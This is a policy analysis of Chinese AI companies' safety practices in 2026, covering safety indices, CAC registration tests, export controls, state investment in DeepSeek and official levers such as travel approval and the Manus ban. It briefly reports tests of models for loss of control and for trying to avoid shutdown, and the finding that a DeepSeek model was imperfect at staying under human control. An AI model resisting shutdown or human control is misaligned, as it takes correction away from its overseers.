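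This index's grades don't measure whether a company has kept its promises. The existential safety grade, for instance, covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities, but companies did not promise to make such plans in the AIIA Commitments. The grades for risk assessment and information sharing are closer to what the companies promised.

Like SemiAnalysis, the institute relies mostly on public information, and it acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. The F grades for risk assessment and the low SemiAnalysis count are therefore not two independent findings, because both partly reflect how little the companies disclose. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, which gave it a chance to fill some of the gaps. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond, and neither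 did xAI or Mistral.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute saw promising signs at some of the lower-ranked companies, including all three Chinese ones. Seven months later, Zhipu's and DeepSeek's grades had fallen and Alibaba's had not changed. Some of the decline may be due to changes in the assessment, because the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined the panel. DeepSeek's F is also somewhat out of date, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, six months before DeepSeek published its risk policy. The lack of a published framework was one of the main complaints against the company.

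### Tests by Chinese groups

Concordia AI runs its own tests instead of relying on what companies publish. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began with models from 15 developers around the world and covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia AI set up the platform partly because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and are not independently verified. Regular testing also shows trends that occasional tests by different groups cannot.

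In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These trends cover all the companies on Concordia AI's platform, including American ones such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they cannot be attributed to the Chinese developers alone. Part of the August increase may also reflect a change in method, since Concordia AI launched a new version of the platform in July.

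The 2025 Commitments Framework has a similar imbalance between misuse and loss of control. A company could carry it out fully and still make little progress on the problem where Concordia AI saw the least improvement.

AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a group in Beijing, tested a DeepSeek model in October without special access from the company. The group found the model safer than earlier versions but still imperfect at staying under human control. Such public tests are still unusual in China. If DeepSeek had published its own results at launch, readers could have compared them with Fangcun AI's and seen whether the company already knew about the problems.

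### Should Western habits be the standard?

In The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*, industry insiders stressed cultural context, saying that Chinese companies have their own ways of reducing AI risks and that it is wrong to view them through a "Western lens". They said this before the Lunar New Year in February 2026, several months before the SemiAnalysis count.

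A Chinese developer has to satisfy regulators before it offers a chatbot to the public, so it may have given some test results to the government without publishing them. Someone who searches only for public system cards could therefore underestimate how much testing goes on. The Future of Life Institute tries to correct for this when it grades companies by giving its reviewers an explanation of Chinese law and standards. The panel also includes Yi Zeng, who works in Beijing. Even so, the reviewers concluded that the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected the country's regulations rather than safety leadership by the companies.

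Western companies are not a very good model. Four of the leading American companies have weakened their promises to pause, and xAI did worse overall than Zhipu and Alibaba.

The argument about culture is more convincing for some risks than for others. Societies disagree about what a chatbot should say on politics or religion, so a foreign benchmark may mark a reasonable Chinese answer as a failure, but they disagree much less about whether it should help with a chemical weapon. Artificial Analysis limited its first index to harms that nearly everyone condemns, leaving out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response to them is a matter of judgement. A Chinese company could therefore hardly attribute a low score on that index to Western bias.

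The reply is weakest on transparency, because the promise to be open with the public comes from a Chinese text, the AIIA Commitments. Releasing a model with no safety information at all would break Commitment V, whatever the custom elsewhere. The companies' failure to publish detailed test results does not breach the commitments, however, and American companies have no right to demand an American-style system card. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have less excuse than the rest, because they also accepted the Seoul Commitments and have not published the safety frameworks that those require.

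Private testing may be enough for a Chinese regulator, who can ask to see the results. An American company that had agreed to hold back a model in return for the same promise from Zhipu or Alibaba could not do that, so it would have to take the Chinese company's word or ask the regulator to vouch for it. A Chinese company could prove that it had kept its promise, without relying on the regulator, by publishing test results or letting an outside group such as Concordia AI examine a model before release.

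## What must a company clear with the government before releasing a model?

Before a company offers a chatbot to the public in China, it must register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The tests for registration mostly cover the content of the model's answers. No binding rule requires a test for frontier risks such as help with biological weapons. Since 16 October 2026, companies have also had to register some transfers of AI technology abroad with the commerce ministry. The ministry also wants to require export licences for the largest models.

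| Step | Status in late 2026 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CAC registration of public AI services | In force since August 2023 | Content control, with some consumer protection |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Advisory | Safety |
| Safety benchmark under the industry ministry (MIIT) | In preparation since July 2026 | Content control and reliability |
| Registration of technology exports | In force since 16 October 2026, as an interim measure | Tracking technology that leaves China |
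| Export bans and licences for 23 AI technologies | Draft | Keeping technology at home, with some safety |
| General AI law | Under study | Not settled |

### Registration with the CAC

The duty to register comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other departments issued in July 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in China. A company must assess the safety of a service and register it if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise large numbers of people, a category that in practice includes any general chatbot.

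The rules exempt research, internal use and services that people in China cannot use. A company can therefore train a frontier model, use it in its own laboratory and sell access to it abroad without registering it with the CAC.

A developer applies through the CAC's provincial office. The developer submits a report on its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of keywords it blocks, and a set of test questions.

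The questions follow a February 2024 technical document by TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, which lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

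The company also tests which questions the model refuses to answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that TC260 considers unsafe to answer, and no more than 5 percent of a sample of harmless ones. The harmless questions include some about China's political system and history, so a chatbot that avoids those subjects would fail.

These tests could include a question about making a bomb, since the list includes terrorism and violence. But they assess single answers, so they do not measure how much a model would help a trained biologist over several weeks of work, or whether an agent would try to avoid being shut down. A model could pass easily and still be dangerous in the ways that the Seoul Commitments were meant to address.

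The CAC had registered 346 systems by the end of March 2025, and had added about 15 a month since the end of 2024. The total excludes failed and withdrawn applications, so it does not show how hard it is to register. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model goes through a simpler local procedure.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes China's rules for AI services hosted in the country as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. It adds that developers train some of this political discipline into the weights. A programmer in Brazil who downloads a Chinese model therefore gets some of the effects of China's content rules, even though the CAC has no authority over them.

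A newer regulation on AI companions also bans companies from offering virtual partners to minors and requires a parent's consent for users under 14, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. These safety rules protect vulnerable users rather than limit what a frontier model can do.

### Safety guidance without legal force

Official guidance pays more attention to frontier risks. TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. Like earlier versions, it covers loss of control among other risks. That month, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

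The previous version of this guidance has more than 30 practical measures for different stages of a model's life, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. During development, a company should be able to restore an earlier version of a model. Before deployment, it should check outside tools for weaknesses, and once the model is running, it should keep logs and watermark the output.

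All of this is advice, so a company could ignore it and still register its chatbot if the chatbot passed the content tests. But the committee that writes the framework also wrote the list of risks and the pass marks for the registration tests, so it could add parts of the advice to those tests fairly easily if the CAC wanted that. AI agents are a likely area for new tests. AI Safety in China also reports that a major Chinese standards body has mapped 11 threats from agents in a 90-page report and proposed eight new standards.

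MIIT began work on a safety benchmark in July 2026. Its National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre invited companies and experts to help build it, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The centre argued that existing frameworks were not good enough and that companies needed a standard testing platform to help them comply with the rules. Testers will combine automated attacks with human review to find invented facts, data leaks and ways around a model's safeguards.

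The benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's list for registration, so the centre has probably adopted that list. If so, the benchmark would help companies prepare for the CAC's tests but would add little on weapons or loss of control. Robustness is the exception, because a model that resists manipulation is also harder to misuse for a cyberattack.

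Chen reports no penalty for companies that don't take the benchmark. But if government buyers began to ask for a good result, the benchmark could matter commercially, as CAICT's certificates do.

### Meetings about overseas access

Export control is a newer concern for AI developers. In June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry led meetings with leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, about restricting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters, whose report ran in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

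The participants discussed limits on both closed and open models, including some that the companies had not yet released. One of the sources said officials also talked about making any leak or theft of a company's AI technology an offence under the national security law. The restrictions might have applied only to future models, and their scope was still under discussion. Neither the ministry nor the three companies responded to Reuters.

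Two of the sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that the United States might use Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work, to exploit flaws in Chinese software. Washington had similar fears about China. In June it had ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its strongest models, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

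At a roundtable in May, some Chinese legal experts had already proposed a tiered system. Basic open-source tools would require a simple filing, and more advanced technology would require a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models off the public market or offer them only inside China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, which gave the proposal some standing, but a roundtable has no power to make rules.

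Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might conclude, as the United States had, that such models are too dangerous to release, especially with open weights.

Webster concludes that officials found the risk of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, because they could have stopped publication but did not. He doubts that officials will restrict open weights out of fear that dissidents could use them, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason for restrictions.

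Webster also warns against reading too much into Xi Jinping's speech of 17 July, which some observers took as a decision in favour of open weights. Xi called for open source and cooperation, but also for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks the government wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

### The export-control draft of October 2026

The proposal that followed was much milder than the ideas from the summer. The commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) published it jointly with the science ministry on 16 October as Notice 48. It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest are in solar power and biomedicine. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

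The list contains 14 export bans and 26 restrictions. According to Xinhua, one ban would cover technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, while AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need an export licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ministries would also ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on key sensitive national data, and behind agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

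It is unclear how the ban on malicious code would apply to a general-purpose model. Any model that is very good at programming can write malicious code without safeguards. If the ministry treated this skill as the banned technology, companies could not legally export some of China's best models. A narrower reading, covering only tools built for attacks, would not affect most of them. The narrower reading is more likely because the ministry expects nearly all AI technology to remain freely exportable. Companies that weaken a model's cyber skills before publishing it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, could also argue more strongly that the ban does not apply to them.

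Models in general would need a licence if they had more than two trillion parameters (mostly the same thing as weights), according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Caixin (财新网). Moonshot's Kimi K2, one of the largest open models of 2025, had about one trillion parameters.

A company knows how many parameters its model has, so it can tell whether the model is large enough to need a licence. But size is a poor guide to danger, because a developer can make a smaller model more capable with better data or longer training. A model of 1.9 trillion parameters could be better at cyberattacks than an older one of 2.5 trillion. DeepSeek's policy handles this better, since it compares models by what they can do in each area of risk.

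### Open weights and hosted services

The ministry's basic test is whether restricted technology leaves China. The table shows how this test would apply to a model above the size limit, based on Xinhua's report of the ministry's explanation.

| How foreigners would get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through the company's programming interface, website or app | No export licence |
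| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence |
| By downloading weights that are already public | No export licence |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| From a cloud that the Chinese company owns abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installed on a foreign customer's own servers | Ordinary licence |

Officials grant an automatic licence to any company that applies correctly. The ministry's phrase for this is 即报即出, roughly "apply and export at once".

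Because hosted services don't need a licence, companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad, while officials get a better view of transfers of sensitive technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Not requiring one also makes sense for safety, because the developer keeps control of a hosted service.

The treatment of open weights is harder to justify on safety grounds, because a rule written mainly to prevent misuse would surely be stricter about releasing a model worldwide than about installing it for one customer. Suppose a developer finishes a model with 2.5 trillion parameters. It would need an ordinary licence to install the model for a single bank in Singapore, but it would get an automatic licence to publish the same weights for everyone in the world, including criminals. Once the weights were public, the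 controls would no longer cover the technology, and the bank could download it.

The rule makes more sense as industrial policy. The ministry wants to support open-source development, which Webster says benefits China in several ways. Programmers around the world build on Chinese models, some may then use Chinese cloud services, and cheap open models put pressure on American companies' prices. A private sale to a foreign customer brings fewer of these benefits and could give valuable know-how to a competitor.

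The ministry's plan for shortening the list also suggests that danger is not its main concern. It said it would remove technologies that were outdated or no longer advanced, whereas a list based on danger would drop a technology once it became harmless. An old method for attacking power stations, for example, might still work very well. The list also includes production methods for solar cells, which have little to do with AI safety.

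Safety is still part of the reason. The ministry mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure, the danger of malicious groups obtaining such tools, and the need to keep AI under human control. The entries on malicious code and software vulnerabilities fit these concerns well. The proposal is also partly diplomatic, since members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes, would get easier access to technology for joint projects.

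The ministry said it had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies before publishing the draft. The consultation may explain why the draft left hosted services alone and made open releases easy, since both matter a great deal to Chinese developers. But officials may have reached the same view without the companies' advice, and no account of that advice is public.

An automatic licence could also become a stronger control later. The company has to apply before it publishes the weights, so the ministry would learn about each large release in advance. If officials changed their minds about open weights, they could stop approving the most capable models automatically, without setting up a new system.

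### Interim registration

One part of Notice 48 already applies. From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any of the listed technologies. The requirement covers selling ownership of a technology to someone abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and coming under foreign ownership or control that gives a foreigner control of the technology. The ministry can add other cases. Companies must also register exports they had started but not finished by 16 October.

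The form attached by the Ministry of Commerce (商务部) requires basic information about the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. It is meant for ordinary sales. An open release has no single recipient and often no price, but a public licence such as DeepSeek's still lets people abroad use the technology.

DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. The report relied on a 22 October announcement by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. That date means the companies took six days at most. The account had an interest in reassuring foreign users, but the speed fits the ministry's description of a light procedure.

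ChinaTechNews calls the result an approval, but the notice requires only that a company register, not that it wait for a decision. The difference may be small in practice, because few managers would go ahead with an export after an official objected.

Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, Xinhua reported, and can ask the ministries if unsure. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows why this might be difficult. Its weights became public around the time of the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), and Zhipu had compared the model's cyber defence skills with those of Mythos 5. Yuyuan Tantian's announcement named only DeepSeek and MiniMax. Zhipu may have registered without publicity or concluded that it did not need to.

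The interim rules have not stopped open releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the duty to register took effect.

### The planned AI law

A general AI law could bring these separate requirements together, but progress on one has been slow. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 refers in general terms to AI risk monitoring and safety supervision, but does not require developers to test for any particular frontier risk.

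Legal scholars have written several drafts of their own. In 2025, one group added whistleblower protection to its draft and widened the scope of ethics reviews, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Such protection could partly make up for the Chinese developers' lack of published whistleblowing policies. A third group, at Nanjing University, has since written its own draft. These drafts may influence officials, but companies are not required to follow them.

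In autumn 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on liability for harm caused by AI (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2, October 2026*). When software such as a chatbot or agent causes harm, the provider is liable only if a court also finds the provider at fault. According to the official commentary, as a system becomes more autonomous, the duty of care on its developer and provider grows relative to the duty on its users. The standard is stricter for robots and other physical AI.

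This could give the voluntary guidance some legal weight. If an agent emptied a customer's bank account, a judge might ask whether its developer had taken the precautions in TC260's framework. A developer that had ignored them would find it harder to argue that it had been careful. But a court can act only after someone has suffered harm and sued, which is little help against the worst frontier risks, such as an engineered pandemic, where a dangerous model needs to be stopped before anyone can use it.

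## How else can the state steer the companies?

Besides using registration and export controls, Chinese officials can refuse to let AI specialists travel, cancel the sale of a company to a foreign buyer, and summon managers for questioning. State investors also own a small part of DeepSeek, with almost no votes. Officials have used these means to control technology, people, data and news content. None of the cases described here shows officials changing a company's decision about a dangerous model.

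### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek first raised money from outside investors in June 2026, taking in about 51 billion yuan. In the autumn it raised about 105.5 billion more, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

State investors reportedly supplied about 2 percent of the money in the first round and 27 percent in the second. The news site The Information obtained these figures, and 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarises them. The state's part in June was about a billion yuan from the national AI fund. The fund put in another billion in the autumn, joined by China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life, the broker Citic Securities and the investment bank CICC.

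The 27 percent figure looks right. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each investor's share of the investors' pool, and the five newcomers add up to about 25 percent of the round. The national AI fund and an investor linked to the state-backed chipmaker SMIC bring the total to about 27 percent.

After the second round, state investors had an interest of about 5 percent in DeepSeek, although they had supplied about 19 percent of the money it raised in the two rounds. The new money paid for new shares, and the existing owners kept theirs. The shares issued in the second round made up about 17.4 percent of the company. State investors paid for 27 percent of those shares, which gave them about 4.7 percent of DeepSeek (0.27 × 17.4). The rest of their interest was what remained of the stake from June.

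A billion yuan buys only a small share of DeepSeek. The national AI fund's first billion bought about 0.28 percent of the company, as 敖 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek首轮融资落地*. The new shares issued in the autumn diluted that stake to 0.23 percent. DeepSeek's valuation had also risen, so the fund's second billion bought only another 0.16 percent.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, autumn 2026 |
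|---|---|---|
| New money | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the new money | About 2% | About 27% |
| Share of the company bought with state money | About 0.3% | About 4.7% |
| National AI fund's direct stake after the round | 0.28% | 0.39% |

### Who has the votes?

State investors have even less say than a 5 percent interest suggests, because most of them are not shareholders of DeepSeek. Their money went into a limited partnership, which holds the shares. 川观新闻 (2026), in *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地*, reports the partnership's stake as 17.265 percent.

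In a limited partnership, the investors share the profits and a general partner makes the decisions. The general partner here is a company 99 percent owned by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. It supplied 0.0001 percent of the partnership's capital but controls the partnership's votes, according to 郭 (2026) in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. China Mobile therefore has an economic interest of about 1.3 percent in DeepSeek but no vote.

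The June round worked the same way, except that one outside investor, the national AI fund, reportedly bought shares directly and kept its voting rights. The other outside investors gave up their votes and agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed on a stock exchange sooner. If each share carries one vote, the state has about 0.39 percent of the votes after both rounds.

Liang directly and indirectly owns about 67 percent of DeepSeek, ITHome reports, and he also controls the votes of the outside investors' partnerships. Before the June funding round, some speculated that the state's main chip investment fund would lead it. Instead, Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself, Jiang and Chen (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

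DeepSeek also seems to have had more bargaining power than its investors. 杨 reports that some investors asked for better terms and found almost no room to negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through this kind of structure. Investors also received fairly little information about the company, so a state investor might not hear about a worrying test result.

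The national AI fund may have influence beyond its votes through a private contract that gives it a veto or a right to information. The reported shareholdings would not reveal such a contract. DeepSeek also needs a lot of money. The price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months of the second round, which is one reason DeepSeek doubled its target. If it needs as much again, it will find it harder to ignore investors who can provide such large sums.

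A listing could give officials more influence than the shares do. DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to 郭. The securities regulator has to clear such a listing, and a company waiting for clearance has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government.

### State investors in Zhipu

Zhipu took state money much earlier than DeepSeek. In 2025, Zhipu's investors included companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Cities usually make such investments to attract jobs, offices and tax revenue, so their aims can differ from those of a ministry in Beijing. Several cities with small stakes may not share a single view on safety, as one large state shareholder would.

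Zhipu's listing in Hong Kong in January 2026 also limited what these investors can demand. The exchange generally requires early investors' special rights, such as a veto over major decisions, to end when a company lists, so Zhipu's state shareholders should have the same votes per share as anyone else. Those votes give them more say than China Mobile has at DeepSeek, but not control, and shareholders have no obvious way to vote on whether Zhipu releases a particular model.

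### Party organisations

The Communist Party can also work from inside a company. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three members, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the necessary conditions for its activities. The Party has about 100 million members, or roughly one in fourteen people in China, so any developer with a few hundred staff almost certainly employs at least three.

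The constitution gives these organisations different roles depending on who owns the company. In a state-owned company such as China Mobile, the Party committee discusses and decides major matters. In a private company, the organisation carries out Party policy, guides and supervises the company in obeying the law, and looks after the staff's interests. It has no general right to overrule the managers.

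In practice, the Party organisation's influence depends on who runs it. If the Party secretary is also a senior manager, an instruction from the Party could pass informally to the people who decide on releases. If the secretary works in human resources and mostly organises study sessions, the organisation may have no influence on models.

Outsiders know very little about how this works at DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot. The groups that supply members to DeepSeek's ethics committee do not include the Party organisation, but a member could still hold a Party post.

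### Special state shares

Special shares, often called golden shares, give the state more influence than an ordinary stake of the same size. A state investor typically buys about 1 percent of a company or one of its subsidiaries and gets a board seat or a say over content.

No law requires AI developers in general to issue these shares. The CAC's 2017 rules on online news provide for them at certain news services, and the best-known cases involve companies with news or media businesses. In April 2021, a company partly owned by a CAC-backed fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. In 2018, the CAC had ordered app stores to suspend downloads of ByteDance's news app, Toutiao. In January 2023, a fund with similar backing took 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary in the media business.

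Both companies also train large AI models, but a director of one subsidiary may not see decisions made in another. It is unclear whether the state's director at ByteDance has ever dealt with a model release.

The ByteDance case still shows that percentages alone can mislead. A 1 percent stake with a board seat could matter far more than China Mobile's larger investment in DeepSeek, which comes with no vote. The national AI fund's direct stake in DeepSeek is small enough to look like a special share, but there are no reports that it carries a board seat or a veto.

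### Permission to travel

Since early 2026, leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official approval to go abroad. Bloomberg first reported this in May, and on 28 September it reported that officials had extended the requirement to some executives' families. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) summarises the second report.

The requirement covers well-known start-up founders and the heads of AI companies that officials consider strategically important. Some executives in AI and chips do work that officials regard as critical to national security, and their spouses and children now need permission even for short trips. Two of Bloomberg's sources said government departments had already told several specialists about the rule for families. Officials expect to add more people to the list.

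China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, some university researchers and managers of state-owned companies. In 2026, officials extended similar limits to people who work for private companies.

The travel limits have also had a clearer legal basis since 15 September, when new rules on leaving and entering China took effect. The rules allow the authorities to stop people from leaving if they might endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to 吳 (2026) in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控*. The rules are public, but the account of who needs approval comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. There is no published list of who needs it, and no figure for how many trips officials have refused.

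The aim is to keep knowledge and talented people in China. Officials became more worried about losing both after Meta bought the AI company Manus. The policy may partly backfire. Bloomberg points out that ambitious researchers could leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission.

Travel approval gives officials power over individuals as well as companies. An executive who wants to take a family holiday abroad has a personal reason to stay on good terms with them. Officials also get a say in who can meet foreign developers in person, whatever the topic.

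### How China cancelled the sale of Manus

The power to cancel a foreign purchase is the best documented of these means. Manus is an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports on its own. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), a South China Morning Post report.

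Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion on 29 December 2025. Ten days later, China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April 2026, the NDRC's office for security reviews of foreign investment banned the purchase and told the parties to cancel it. In its announcement, carried in CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026), the office cited laws and regulations but did not explain what the danger was.

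Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* points out that the Manus deal appeared to take place outside China, since the buyer was American and the seller was registered in Singapore. Chinese officials evidently cared more about where Manus came from than where it was registered.

The parties complied. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind it down, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). In August, Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again. It said it would delete some users' data from the period since the purchase, to comply with rules in "specific parts of the world".

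Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) says it was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in Chinese AI since the review rules took effect in 2021. One case is not enough to tell how often officials would go this far.

The government has tried to limit the alarm over its ban on Meta's acquisition of Manus. "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment," said Li Chao, an NDRC spokesman quoted in Deng's *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*. The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian made a similar argument in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad*. Both statements are compatible with the ban, because officials can welcome foreign investors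 who buy a small stake and still refuse to let one buy a whole company.

Neither the move to Singapore nor the completion of the sale protected the sale from review, which matters for other agreements. However, the review covers foreign investment, so it would not clearly apply to two developers who agreed to delay a dangerous model without either buying a stake in the other.

### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

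In September 2026, the CAC began to investigate whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had let their users' data reach Anthropic. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported the investigation, citing people with knowledge of the matter.

The inquiry began with a report that Anthropic, an American company, published on 10 September. The report accused the Chinese developers Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime of passing their customers' requests to Anthropic's Claude models and collecting the answers. Anthropic said they did this to train their own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation.

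Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges with Claude. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million, Moonshot for about 23 million and DeepSeek for more than 12 million, all within two weeks in July. In one ten-day period, almost 300,000 of Moonshot's requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026).

The CAC summoned all seven companies but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. If the volume of copying had been the main concern, Alibaba would have been the obvious target. This suggests that officials were more worried about sensitive Chinese data going to an American company than about distillation.

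Regulators questioned staff at both companies. By 22 September, the regulators had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. The CAC can summon a company and make it withdraw a product without going to court.

The inquiry affected other companies even without a penalty. Several Chinese AI developers began their own audits, as Rahmoune (2026) reported in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête*. After seeing the regulator question two competitors, a manager will probably check every kind of data the company sends abroad. That could include safety test results, even if the CAC never mentions them.

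### Has any of this changed a safety decision?

The cases above contain no clear evidence of the state steering companies on safety, such as an official telling a developer to delay a model after a bad test or a state shareholder insisting on a stricter risk threshold. The money helped DeepSeek buy computing power, and the known special shares concerned media businesses. Travel approval and the Manus ban were meant to keep people and technology in China, and the CAC inquiry was about data.

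Officials could have prompted some of the precautions that companies took in 2026. Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 soon after it attended the commerce ministry's summer meetings about foreign access to advanced models. The timing fits official pressure and Zhipu's own explanation equally well, since the model's strong cyber skills would be a good reason for caution even without such pressure.

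MiniMax's plan to offer some of M4's capabilities only to approved Chinese institutions is a similar case. A company might do this because it was worried about misuse, or because it knew officials wanted to keep the most advanced capabilities inside the country. It is unclear from the decision alone which motive mattered more.

The lack of a documented case is also fairly weak evidence that officials have never intervened. If they phoned a developer and asked it to wait a month before publishing its weights, the call would leave no public record, and the developer would have little reason to mention it. A ban on a $2 billion purchase has to be public because both parties must act on it. Officials who can cancel a completed sale and stop an executive from boarding a plane could probably also delay a release, even if the state owned no shares in the company.

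## Do the companies ever depart from official policy?

No Chinese AI developer is known to have openly refused an official instruction about a frontier model. Several have acted before officials had settled on a policy, and Zhipu's co-founder argued publicly for open models while the commerce ministry was considering limits on foreign access. But most of what the companies did was good for business and acceptable to the government, so it is hard to tell whether the companies or the government made the decisions.

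### Three views of the companies

Some researchers think large Chinese companies increasingly carry out state policy, whoever owns them. In *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2020), the political scientist Meg Rithmire argues that China has moved beyond state capitalism, in which the state acts as an owner or investor. In her account, the Communist Party intervenes in markets to protect its own survival, and the interests of state and private owners have blended. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by a Swedish government agency, treats open-source releases and international signals about AI safety as ways China carries out its AI strategy. If the report is right, a safety promise from Zhipu is partly a form of diplomacy.

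Others see the developers as commercial companies that obey the law, as companies do elsewhere. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a wide range of developers with different plans for making money from open weights. It calls the government's support substantial, but not the only reason for their success. The economist Nicholas Lardy made a broader argument in his book *Markets over Mao*. He denied that China was state capitalist, partly because private companies were growing and earned better returns than state-owned ones (Tsai 2015, *Book Review Roundtable*). But high returns are weak evidence of independence, since a very profitable company may still do what officials ask.

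A third possibility is that companies act freely until the state takes an interest. This fits Webster's account of open weights, which officials could have stopped but did not, and the sale of Manus, which they cancelled only after it was complete.

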